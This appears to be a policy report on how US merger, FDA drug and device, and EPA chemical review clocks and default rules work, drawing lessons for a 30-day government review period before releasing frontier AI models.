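The FTC went to court in 2025 to block two medical technology deals. Edwards Lifesciences wanted to buy JenaValve for $945 million, which would have combined the only two companies with clinical trials under way for a particular heart-valve device. After a hearing lasting several days, the judge issued a preliminary injunction and the companies abandoned the deal. The FTC also tried to stop the private equity firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices. The judge had the final say on whether that deal could go ahead and ruled against the FTC, though the FTC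 says its lawsuit still prompted the companies to sell part of a competing business.

Companies get no immunity when the wait expires, so an agency can let a deal pass in the first month without certifying that it is harmless. Either agency can sue after closing, under the same legal test, and so can state attorneys general and private plaintiffs. The agencies can also challenge deals too small to need a filing. Collins notes that suits after closing are much less common, and Elzinga's results suggest one reason an agency would rather sue before closing.

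### How many deals the agencies stop

Companies reported 2,006 transactions in fiscal year 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025. The agencies opened initial investigations into about one in ten. They issued 41 second requests, or 2.1% of the 1,944 deals eligible for one. Second requests were much more common among the largest deals, with 4 of the 19 worth over $10 billion receiving one.

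The agencies took enforcement action against 18 transactions that year, including two that companies had not reported under the act. They sued over five and settled five others with consent orders or decrees. The companies abandoned four and restructured the remaining four after officials raised concerns. The agencies act against roughly one reported deal in a hundred, though the rate is inexact because some of these deals were reported in an earlier year.

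A low rate could mean that most mergers are harmless, that the agencies miss or tolerate harmful ones, or that companies don't propose deals they expect to lose. The annual figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The few deals that get a full investigation face a long delay. The average merger investigation took 12.3 months in 2025, up from 8.1 months between 2011 and 2016, according to *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), a report by the technology trade association ACT. ACT adds that delay alone can make companies abandon a deal, whatever its merits. *Agency Time Report Volume 6* (2026), a count by the law firm Akin, finds that review times continued to drop in 2026. It also notes that the agencies have announced outcomes for only 14 of the 41 investigations from fiscal 2025. Averages based on public announcements could therefore leave out most cases, including any that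 the agencies closed without an announcement.

### Penalties for going early

A company that breaks the notice or waiting rules faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each day of the violation, or about $19.4 million a year. The agencies generally don't seek penalties for a first, accidental failure to file if the company corrects it promptly and explains the mistake. They received 31 late filings of this kind in fiscal 2025 and brought three civil penalty cases.

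In one of those cases, Verdun Oil, which shared its management with XCL Resources, had agreed to buy EP Energy for $1.4 billion. According to the FTC's January 2025 complaint, EP let Verdun and XCL take over significant parts of its daily operations before the deal closed. The three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, and a court entered the final judgment in February 2026.

The sum was only 0.4% of the purchase price, which may seem a weak deterrent. The waiting rule applied even though the companies had not formally closed the deal early, because the buyer had started to run the business during the waiting period. A waiting period for AI would need a similar rule if it were meant to cover a developer that uses a model internally or gives it to customers before the official release date.

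The penalties also discourage companies from giving false or incomplete information. Amedisys, a home health company, agreed to pay $1.1 million in a case over a false certification that it had fully answered the Justice Department's requests for documents. In another case, the department alleges that the investment firm KKR altered and withheld documents and sometimes failed to file at all. The maximum penalty in that case exceeds $650 million. A judge was still considering KKR's motion to dismiss in July 2026.

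### The dispute over the form

Nobody in the recent litigation disputed that large mergers require notice. They argued over how much the notice should contain.

The FTC had used much the same form since 1978. In 2023 it proposed 34 new categories of information, and after heavy opposition it adopted about 20 of them in 2024. The longer form took effect on 10 February 2025. Companies had to say more about the structure of their businesses and the markets they compete in, so that staff could spot problem deals within the first 30 days.

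The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and on 12 February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck the form down. The act lets the FTC require information that is "necessary and appropriate", which the judge read to mean that the benefits must reasonably outweigh the costs. He found that the agency had not substantiated its claims that the new form would catch more illegal mergers or save enough staff time, and had not properly explained why it rejected cheaper alternatives.

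The new form would have cost an estimated $139.3 million a year and taken about three times as long to complete, ITIF notes in its comments to the agencies. That is roughly $36,000 for each of the 3,851 filings in fiscal 2025. The cost is small for a company making a $200 million purchase, but nearly everyone who files pays it, and about 98% of deals never receive a second request. ITIF particularly objects to the questions about suppliers and customers because it believes the deals that receive a second request nearly always involve competitors.

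The agencies say the old form does not give them enough information to review a modern merger. In March 2026 an appeals court refused to keep the new form in force during the appeal, so the old one came back into use. The court has put the appeal on hold until 31 December 2026 while the agencies consider another version of the form. They hoped to propose one by the end of the year, but had not done so by 11 August.

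The longer form was compulsory for only about 13 months, so it is hard to say who is right about its benefits. The rate of second requests fell from 3.0% in fiscal 2024 to 2.1% in fiscal 2025, but the drop doesn't show whether the form helped, because a better form could raise the rate by exposing more problems or lower it by answering questions earlier.

The case shows the risk of leaving the contents of an AI release notice to be decided later. Officials have only 30 days to review a merger, so they depend heavily on what they receive on the first day. If an AI law required notice but left the details to an agency, developers could challenge those details in the same way, and the agency would need evidence that each item was worth its cost.

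### What happened when smaller deals became exempt

The best evidence on what merger notice achieves comes from an amendment Congress passed in 2000, which raised the main threshold for notice from $15 million to $50 million. When it took effect in February 2001, a large group of deals became exempt at once. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used the change as a natural experiment, with data on about 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011.

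The effect on the agencies' knowledge was immediate. The yearly averages below come from Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018).

| Deals | Measure | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt | Notices | 1,732 | 5 |
| Newly exempt | Investigations | 160 | 12 |
| Still above the threshold | Notices | 1,240 | 950 |
| Still above the threshold | Investigations | 286 | 250 |

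The agencies kept their power to investigate the exempt deals. They almost stopped using it, presumably because they no longer heard about them.

Wollmann then looked at how companies responded. Merger activity of every kind was lower after 2001, so simply counting deals before and after would be misleading. He instead compared mergers between companies in the same industry, which are more likely to harm competition, with other mergers. If companies responded to the exemption, same-industry mergers should have risen relative to the others, but only among newly exempt mergers.

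Wollmann estimates about 324 additional mergers between competitors each year. The estimate was 235 when he left out deals above $150 million, to compare transactions of more similar size, and 241 when he left out the software industry. These are increases of roughly a fifth to a quarter. Over ten years, the companies acquired in the additional mergers in his main estimate had about $53 billion in revenue.

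His explanation is deterrence. Competitors often don't propose a merger if they expect the government to examine it and perhaps block it. This would also explain why so few reported deals end in court.

Stapp accepts that the change increased merger activity but doubts that it did harm. The industry codes that Wollmann used are often far broader than real markets, so two companies with the same code may not compete. Blocked mergers were also too rare to show an effect, at about 13 a year before the change and 9 after. Stapp suggests that companies may have moved from larger deals to smaller ones, or responded to lower regulatory costs.

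Those alternatives fit the data less well. If companies had switched to smaller targets, same-industry mergers between $50 million and $150 million should have declined relative to other deals of that size, but they did not noticeably do so. If cheaper paperwork were the explanation, mergers between companies that don't compete should also have increased. Stapp is right about harm, however, because the 2019 study could not distinguish damaging mergers from useful ones, as Wollmann himself said.

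Wollmann's later work on kidney dialysis addresses this objection for one industry. Patients need treatment several times a week and go somewhere nearby, so buying a single clinic can eliminate local competition even in a tiny deal. Companies bought about 4,000 clinics between 1996 and 2017 and had to report only around half of those purchases. The FTC made the buyer give up the clinic in nearly 90% of reported acquisitions that would have created highly concentrated local markets. For exempt acquisitions of this kind, the rate was close to zero, even where the buyer gained a local monopoly.

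After exempt acquisitions that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rates fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalisation rates rose by 4 points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis deal would have brought benefits of about $2.1 billion for $10 million in agency costs. The benefit figure comes from a model and leaves out the companies' own compliance costs, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if the gap were much smaller. Dialysis is unusual, though, because Medicare sets most of the prices, so clinics compete on quality and weaker competition harms patients' health.

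The evidence outside dialysis is more mixed, so the effect of the 2001 change on the whole economy is less certain than its effect on dialysis patients. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* associates the change with a shift towards deals within the same industry and by repeat buyers, but also towards larger deals, with sharp differences between goods and services.

Thresholds also affect how companies structure and announce their deals. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart find an abnormal number of deals structured to fall just short of review, although the act forbids companies to manipulate a deal's value to avoid it. Companies may also keep quiet about exempt deals. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann finds that in the decade after 2001, the number of deals without a published price rose by nearly 50% relative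 to the number with one. An AI developer could similarly stop a training run just below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

These results support requiring notice of small mergers, but they are weaker evidence for notice on its own. The 2001 change removed the duty to report and the duty to wait at the same time. Before then, the agency could hold up the exempted companies' deals and take them to court. Wollmann's estimates therefore measure the combined effect of notice, waiting and possible court action, and a rule that only required companies to send a form might deter much less.

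### Thirty days for a merger and thirty for an AI model

The AI order's 30-day period is as long as the first waiting period for mergers, but it doesn't bar developers from releasing a model before it ends. A developer that releases a model on the third day of government access owes no penalty, while two companies that close a merger on the third day of their waiting period could owe $53,088 for each day until they correct the violation.

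The order also gives officials no way to extend the window. A tester who found something alarming on day 29 could only ask for more time. Merger staff also make such requests, and companies usually agree, but those companies know that refusing may lead to a lawsuit. They can also estimate their risk, because courts have decided merger cases for decades under a known legal test.

Section 3 of the AI order gives no court a role in stopping a release and sets no test for a court to apply. The merger act could be purely procedural because the Clayton Act already made some mergers illegal. The order has no similar rule behind it and does not itself make it illegal to release a model, however capable. Officials who wanted to stop a release would have to use some other law, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June 2026. Merger officials have to go to court before they can stop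 a deal, but the department did not, so Anthropic would have had to go to court itself to get its models back online.

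## FDA review clocks for drugs and medical devices

If antitrust officials do nothing for 30 days, they usually lose the chance to examine a merger before it closes. One Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clock works the same way. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after the agency receives its plans, unless the agency orders a hold. Under several other clocks, including the one for permission to sell the drug, the company must wait for a decision, even if the FDA is six months late. Kevin Hassett presumably had this kind in mind when he compared AI models with "an FDA drug".

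Between 1938 and 1962, though, silence from the FDA was enough to put a drug on sale.

### Thalidomide and the 60-day default

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938, a year after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The act required manufacturers to apply to the FDA before selling a new drug and to include evidence that it was safe. The application took effect on the 60th day after filing, and the company could then start selling, unless the agency objected. Officials could postpone that date to as late as the 180th day or refuse the application after offering a hearing.

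In the second week of September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The 60-day review period was due to end around 11 November. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA a month earlier, and she thought the evidence of safety was thin.

On 10 November Kelsey told the company that its application was incomplete. The agency did not count an incomplete application as filed, so Merrell had to send more material, which it did in January 1961, starting another 60 days. In February Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after long use of the drug, and she asked Merrell what it knew. In May she asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961 a German paediatrician linked thalidomide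 to birth defects, and the German manufacturer withdrew it within days. Merrell gave up its American application in March 1962, 18 months after first submitting it for a 60-day review.

If Kelsey had used only the longest postponement that the act allowed, it would have ended around 11 March 1961, eight months before the warning from Germany. She would then have needed grounds to refuse the drug, and nerve damage in some long-term users might not have been enough. A fixed wait three times the standard length would therefore probably not have kept thalidomide off the market. Restarting the count did keep it off, but that depended on one reviewer's persistence and a generous reading of "incomplete".

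Thalidomide still reached some American patients because Merrell had sent more than two million tablets to over 1,000 doctors for what it called research. The law allowed this without the FDA's permission. At least 17 children in the United States were born with defects linked to the drug, compared with thousands in other countries.

In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which removed the rule that an application took effect by itself. The FDA now had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing on refusing it, but a missed deadline no longer put the drug on sale. Companies also had to show that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe. (Congress made a similar change for new chemicals in 2016.)

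The new default made patients wait longer for useful drugs as well as harmful ones. In the late 1950s the FDA approved most new medicines within a few months, but the process slowed as the agency added checks after thalidomide and other failures, according to a summary of later research by Harvard University.

### Thirty days before a human trial

The 1962 amendments also strengthened the FDA's authority over research on people. A company that wants to run a trial files an investigational new drug application, or IND, which describes animal test results, how the company makes the drug, what the trial will involve and who will run it. According to the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the IND exempts the drug from the usual approval requirement, so the company can lawfully ship it to researchers.

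Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), an investigational new drug application goes into effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, or sooner if the agency agrees. Until then, researchers may not give the drug to anyone. Most trials can begin once the 30 days are over.

The FDA stops a drug trial by ordering a *clinical hold*. It may do so if the trial would expose people to an unreasonable risk, if the researchers are not qualified, or if the company has not supplied enough information to judge the risk. The last ground matters most when the review period is short, because it lets officials stop a trial without first proving that the drug is dangerous. They can order a hold by telephone, and can do so after a trial has started.

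Companies have objected to this speed. One wanted holds to take effect only after a sponsor had exhausted its appeals, except where people's safety or rights were at stake. FDA replied in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that its procedures had to suit a process that gives reviewers "little time to decide" whether a study should begin. A hold delayed by months of appeals would come too late to stop a trial due to start on day 30.

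A hold also means that a trial can no longer start by default and needs the FDA's consent. Suppose the FDA receives an IND on 1 April. The trial could start on 1 May, but on 28 April the agency orders a hold because the animal tests were too short. The company sends a complete response on 10 July. FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds; Confirmation of Effective Date* (1999) describes a 30-day limit for the agency's reply, which makes it due by 9 August. If the agency misses that date, the trial still cannot start. A second request in a merger case is weaker, since the companies can comply with it and wait out the remaining days.

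The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application (IND)* requires a company to get written authorisation from the FDA before starting emergency research on patients who cannot give informed consent, such as people who arrive at hospital unconscious. The FDA has 30 days to answer, but if it is late, the company must keep waiting. Trials of riskier medical devices follow the usual rule, which lets the company start after 30 days unless the FDA objects.

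Letting an early drug trial start unless the FDA objects is tolerable partly because the trial is small. A few dozen volunteers take the drug, doctors watch them, and the company can stop the trial. The most similar stage of an AI release is giving selected partners access to a hosted model. Executive Order 14409 gives officials no equivalent of an FDA hold before that stage, even if the developer has given them too little information.

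### Goals, legal limits and actual times for new drugs

After the trials, the company applies to sell the drug. The statute still contains the 180-day limit from 1962, but the company and the FDA may agree to extend it. In practice, both work to goals that the FDA negotiates with industry in return for user fees, which companies have paid since 1992. These goals differ from the legal limits, and for devices the same number of days can refer to two different things.

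| Route | What starts the count | Time in the statute | The FDA's goal | If the FDA is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial | FDA receives the IND | 30 days | 30 days | Trial may start |
| New drug, standard review | Filing date, 60 days after submission | 180 days, or longer by agreement | 10 months, for 90% of applications | No sale |
| New drug, priority review | Filing date, 60 days after submission | 180 days, or longer by agreement | 6 months, for 90% of applications | No sale |
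| Device, 510(k) | FDA receives an acceptable submission | Notice at least 90 days before sale | 90 FDA days, for 95% of submissions | No sale |
| Device, premarket approval | FDA receives an acceptable application | 180 days | 180 FDA days for 90% of applications, or 320 with an advisory panel | No sale |

The drug goals in the table apply to drugs with a new active ingredient. The FDA spends the first 60 days checking whether the application is complete enough to review, and may refuse to file it. If a company submits an application on 1 March 2026, the filing date is 30 April. The FDA aims to finish a standard review by the end of February 2027 and a priority review by 30 October 2026. It gives priority review to drugs that could significantly improve on existing treatment. Applications for other drugs have the same goals, but the FDA counts from the submission date.

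If the company sends a major amendment during the review, the agency can add three months. The agency can also end the review cycle by sending a *complete response letter*, which lists the problems that prevent approval. This meets the review goal even though the drug hasn't been approved. When the company replies, a new cycle begins, with a goal of two or six months depending on how much new information the reply contains.

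For this reason, the FDA can meet nearly all its deadlines while many drugs take much longer. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The 2001 average was still almost twice the ten-month goal then in force. In 2024, the agency's drug centre approved 50 novel drugs, about three quarters of them in the first review cycle and the rest after at least one more.

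The default also determines who suffers if the agency is short of staff. The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after a mass exodus the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). If the vacancies slow a review, the company and its patients wait, but if they slow the screening of an IND, a trial that should have been put on hold might begin.

### Two routes for medical devices

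Most new devices that need a submission go through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the 1938 act as amended in 1976. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, known as the predicate. This is easier than showing from scratch that the device is safe and effective.

The 510(k) began as a notice with a waiting period. The 1976 law required manufacturers to notify the FDA at least 90 days before putting a device on the market, and a company that heard nothing could go ahead. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 made companies wait for an order from the agency, a change Congress had made for drugs in 1962. The statute still requires at least 90 days' notice, and the FDA has a separate goal of finishing its review within 90 days.

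That goal counts only *FDA days*, which exclude the time a submission is on hold while the company answers questions. Suppose the FDA receives a 510(k) on 1 March and asks for more test results 60 days later, on 30 April. The company replies in 150 days, within the 180 days allowed, and the count resumes on 27 September. If the agency clears the device on 27 October, it has met its 90-day goal, although 240 days have passed since it received the submission.

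To discourage this, the FDA and the industry also share a goal of 112 days for the average total time, including holds, for submissions in fiscal 2025 to 2027. In recent years, the average has been closer to four or five months.

Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves, and usually requires clinical trials. The FDA first decides whether the application is complete enough to file. Here too, it can stop the count of days if information is missing. Its goal is to reach a decision within 180 FDA days, or 320 if it consults a panel of outside experts.

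An AI rule could copy the FDA's practice of counting only the authority's own days. This would stop a developer from using up the window by answering questions slowly, which it can do under any fixed period that ends on a planned launch date. But it would also let officials prolong the review by asking another question. The FDA's second goal, for total time, partly remedies this by making the time spent on hold visible.

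### The one-to-two-month vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced a faster review for drugs that serve national priorities, such as treating an unmet need, bringing manufacturing to the United States or lowering prices. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* gives a target of one to two months, compared with six or more under its other priority programmes. The standard for approval does not change. The FDA named nine voucher recipients that October and approved the first drug on 9 December.

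The short clock depends on work done before it starts. In a fact sheet on the programme, the FDA asks companies to send manufacturing data and proposed labels at least 60 days before the final part of the application. A company might send these on 1 March, complete the application on 30 April and get a decision on 30 June. The review would count as two months, but the agency would have had some of the material for four. Under the fact sheet, every stage is a flexible target and reviewers can ask for an extension.

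By November 2026 the agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). The programme brought approval forward by eight months or more for several of these drugs, which is good evidence that the usual ten months include a lot of waiting. The evidence that the FDA could review every drug this quickly is weaker, because officials considered how complete a drug's results were when selecting drugs for the programme, and senior staff gave these applications unusual attention.

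It is also too early to judge whether the fast reviews missed anything, because the first approval is only a year old and serious side effects can take years to emerge. RAPS's *DIA* reports that Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". Others worry more about favouritism than speed. American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* describes concerns about the vouchers' legal basis and their use as a "lucrative gift" to favoured companies.

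The pilot programme may already be over. The FDA has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026. Reuters reported on 12 November that the FDA had shelved the programme, and one Reuters source said new applications were not advancing, but the health department says the programme is continuing. McGovern writes that career scientists have resumed control of the timetable for the nine drugs still in it.

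The FDA aimed for reviews of one to two months and had trouble sustaining that pace, even with clinical trials already complete and much of the paperwork submitted early. The AI order allows officials at most one month. They may need less time if they only have to decide whether a model passes a hacking threshold, but they would need much more for anything like a drug review.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

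A review deadline can influence a decision even when missing it has no legal effect on the product. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They suspected that reviewers short of time approved some drugs before resolving every safety question.

To test this, they compared new drugs approved in the last two months before an FDA deadline with drugs approved at other times. They mainly measured whether each drug later left the market for safety reasons and whether it received a new boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning.

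Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a new boxed warning. Both estimates were very uncertain, and the true ratio for withdrawals could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 28.

The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, also said that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before a deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the drugs in the comparison group are unusual. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since a drug approved in its second review cycle could be close to its second deadline but long past its first.

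FDA economists sent the journal a letter listing errors in the data, and Carpenter published a correction in July. He admitted omitting four or five boxed warnings but said that the FDA had missed many itself. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the old and new results for drugs with either a boxed warning or a withdrawal:

| | Approved near a deadline | Approved at other times |
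|---|---|---|
| Original study, March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected figures, July 2008 | 15% (of 88 drugs) | 5% (of 226 drugs) |

The gap remained, but it shrank from nearly fivefold to threefold. The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. With so few cases, four or five missing warnings change the ratio substantially, and so would putting a similar number of drugs in the wrong group.

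In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed. When the deadline for standard drugs fell from 12 months to 10 after 1997, their peak moved to the tenth month.

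They then examined later safety problems in 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease treated, the manufacturer's experience, the year and whether the drug had priority. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The standard errors imply ranges of roughly 1.2 to 9 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Drugs approved near a deadline also had more safety alerts.

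FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They found several clear errors in the data and thought the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems.

Carpenter and colleagues had some evidence of how rushed reviews might do harm. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of too little time at the end of a review, when the agency consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. The researchers also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee, but for drugs approved right before the deadline, the drop was significant in only one of their two models.

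Another possibility is that the drugs themselves were different. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* notes that drugs from the FDA's expedited pathways more often need safety action later. Some of those pathways accept less complete evidence, so drugs approved quickly can have more problems later even if reviewers did not rush. The 2012 analysis adjusted for priority status but could not adjust for everything that makes an application difficult.

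The evidence that deadlines affect when officials decide is strong, because the peak in decisions moved when the deadline did. It is still unsettled whether deadlines also make those decisions worse. Carpenter did not want to abandon deadlines. A modest increase in safety problems could be worth accepting if patients got many useful drugs a year sooner.

Carpenter and colleagues describe a plausible reason for officials to put meeting a deadline ahead of caution. Everyone can see a missed deadline at once, and it may cost the agency money, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. Officials testing an AI model would face a similar imbalance if a company had already announced its launch date.

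### Updates agreed in advance

A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, but software changes often. A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If it made such a change every month and each review took three months, it would always have about three submissions pending and would be selling a version three months old.

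A company can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original application for a device, describing future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without filing again. The agency accepted an early plan in February 2020 for software that guides medical staff in taking ultrasound images of the heart. Congress put such plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices two years later.

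A plan has three parts: a list of the specific modifications the company intends to make, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, a plan for software that looks for bleeding in brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from two more brands of scanner. Before release, each new version would have to find at least 92% of the bleeds in a fixed set of scans kept out of training, with no more false alarms than before. The company would need a new submission for the software to look for tumours as well, because that is a different use.

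The plan resembles a general permit more than a faster review. The FDA reviews it once, and the company can then make the changes it covers without waiting again. The company keeps records that inspectors can check, and a change outside the plan can make the device illegal to sell.

A similar plan could spare AI developers from giving notice of every update, since they update their models often and few updates matter to national security. A developer and a testing agency could agree in advance that a cheaper version or a stricter safety filter would need no new notice, as long as the model's scores on certain dangerous tasks rose by no more than a set amount. Anthropic could have used such a plan to add the filter it trained for Fable 5 in June 2026, if the government had not already taken the model offline.

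The device plans work because each product has a defined use and a clear measure of failure, but a frontier model has neither. Training it to write better code may also make it better at finding software flaws, and nobody can list in advance every ability that might improve. A plan for frontier models would probably have to exclude large training runs and cover only changes with fairly predictable effects.

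A further difficulty in the United States is that the government's test is classified. Officials would have to either run it on each version, which would bring back the wait, or agree on a separate test that the company could use.

Small updates can also add up. For example, a plan might allow a model's hacking score to rise by 3% with each monthly update. If the developer compares each version with the one before, the score could rise by 43% in a year without violating the plan. If it compares every version with the one that officials tested, the total increase cannot exceed 3%. The law on device plans includes a similar safeguard. When another manufacturer uses the device as a predicate, it may compare its product only with the version that the FDA cleared, not with later updated versions.

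## The 90-day notice for new chemicals

A drug company brings years of clinical trials to the FDA, but a company with a new industrial chemical often has no safety tests, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to estimate from the chemical's structure what harm it might do. Notice of an AI model is more like notice of a chemical than a drug application in that the product is new, its maker knows most about it, and no standard test suits every case. Congress has also changed what happens when the 90 days run out. Until 2016 a company could start production if the EPA had done nothing by then, and since 2016 it has had to wait for a decision.

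### What the manufacturer sends

Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 applies to anyone who plans to make or import a chemical that is not on the EPA's inventory of substances in commerce. It also applies to some new uses of chemicals already on the inventory. About 62,000 substances were on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and the agency added them to the inventory without reviewing them.

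The company must file a *premanufacture notice* at least 90 days before it starts. Under the current text of section 5 in the U.S. Code, the notice includes any information the company has on the chemical's effects on health or the environment. The company also describes how it will make the chemical, how much it expects to produce, and what the chemical is for.

The company usually doesn't have to run new tests. The EPA estimated that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Such tests can take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so companies have little incentive to run them voluntarily.

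The EPA fills the gap with computer models that compare the new chemical with similar ones already tested. In 2001 the manufacturer PPG Industries checked some of the models' predictions for polymers. The predictions were highly accurate for toxicity to rainbow trout but wrong about a quarter of the time for effects on algae growth. EPA officials told GAO that the models were more likely to produce a false alarm than to miss a danger, though they based this on limited studies.

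AI officials who receive only a developer's summary of its own tests are in much the same position as the EPA.

A notice also describes plans, which can change. A company may later produce far more of the chemical or sell it for other purposes. It doesn't have to tell the EPA unless the agency has made a rule covering that new use. GAO found that the agency made such rules for only a small percentage of new chemicals. An AI developer's description of a model's intended uses would go out of date in the same way.

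### The old default

Before 2016, the EPA had to act within the notice period or let production begin. The earlier law, in the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* (2011), made it difficult to restrict a chemical the agency knew little about. Officials had to find both that they lacked the information for a reasoned evaluation and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or would reach people or the environment in substantial quantities.

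They also had to issue a proposed order at least 45 days before the period ended (by day 45 of a 90-day wait). If the company filed detailed objections within 30 days, the order did not take effect, and the agency had to ask a federal court for an injunction unless it changed its mind because of the objections. Antitrust officials face a similar burden, but they can extend their waiting period by demanding documents, and they don't have to act by the halfway point.

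EPA staff first screened the notices, often using the models, and gave a full review to about 20%. The agency dropped the other 80% or so from further review and allowed those chemicals onto the market, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. GAO concluded in 2005 that the process gave only "limited assurance" that the agency would identify risks before a chemical went on sale.

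### What changed in 2016

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act reversed the default, as Congress had done for drugs in 1962. The EPA must now make a finding on every notice before production can start.

If the EPA finds that a chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may begin without waiting for the 90 days to end. If the chemical does present an unreasonable risk, the EPA must limit or ban it. The law also covers the many cases in between, where the EPA has too little information, sees a possible risk, or expects substantial exposure. Congress changed "and" to "or" in the old test, so a lack of information is now enough by itself to put a chemical in this middle group.

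In these uncertain cases, the EPA must issue an order that restricts the chemical as far as necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. The company may start production within those limits while it gathers any information the agency wants. For example, an order might cap the yearly volume, require workers to wear respirators and forbid releases into rivers until the company finishes a toxicity study. The agency can also forbid production until the tests are done, but it rarely does.

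An AI law could allow a similar conditional start. If officials had not finished testing a model, they could let the developer offer it as a hosted service to a limited group of customers, but not publish the weights. The limited release of GPT-5.6 was similar, though apparently without a formal order.

If the EPA misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee, unless it certifies that the company caused the delay. The agency must still make a decision, and the company still cannot start.

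### Ninety days on paper

The 90 days begin only after the EPA checks that a notice is complete, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). The agency can extend the period by up to 90 more days for good cause, but it must publish its reasons and a court can review them. Between 2016 and early 2023 it did so only once, because of a government shutdown, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023).

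The agency instead relies on "voluntary suspensions", in which the company agrees to stop the count. Suppose a company sends a notice on 1 March 2026 and the 90 days begin on 15 March. On 3 June, day 80, the company agrees to a suspension of 200 days. The count resumes on 20 December, and on 28 December the EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to be harmful. The decision officially comes on day 88, almost ten months after the company sent the notice.

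EPA officials told GAO that they did not consider the reviews late because they had obtained suspensions in almost all cases. The suspensions are voluntary only in a limited sense, since a company that refuses one still cannot start without a decision. Refusing would have been much more attractive under the old default.

### Before and after

The table combines the EPA's current statistics with its *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* and GAO's 2023 figures. The earlier count of pending cases comes from a legal note, *EPA Confirms It Will Regulate Most New Chemicals*, and the later one from *New Chemicals Analysis* (2026) by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association. Years are fiscal years, except in the row on 90-day decisions.

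| Measure | Old default | New default |
|---|---|---|
| Premanufacture notices per year | 617 (2010–2015) | 179 (2019–2024) |
| New chemicals entering production per year | 382 (2010–2015) | 133 (2019–2024) |
| Notices that received a formal finding | About 20% | All, by law |
| Notices ending in an order or a withdrawal | 9% (1979–June 2016) | 81% (2022–2024) |
| Reviews finished within 90 days | Production could start anyway | 0–14% a year (2017–May 2022) |
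| Cases under review | 334 (June 2016) | 446 (January 2026) |

The 9% includes only withdrawals by submitters facing regulatory action, while the 81% includes all withdrawals and some notices for microorganisms and new uses. These differences are too small to explain the gap.

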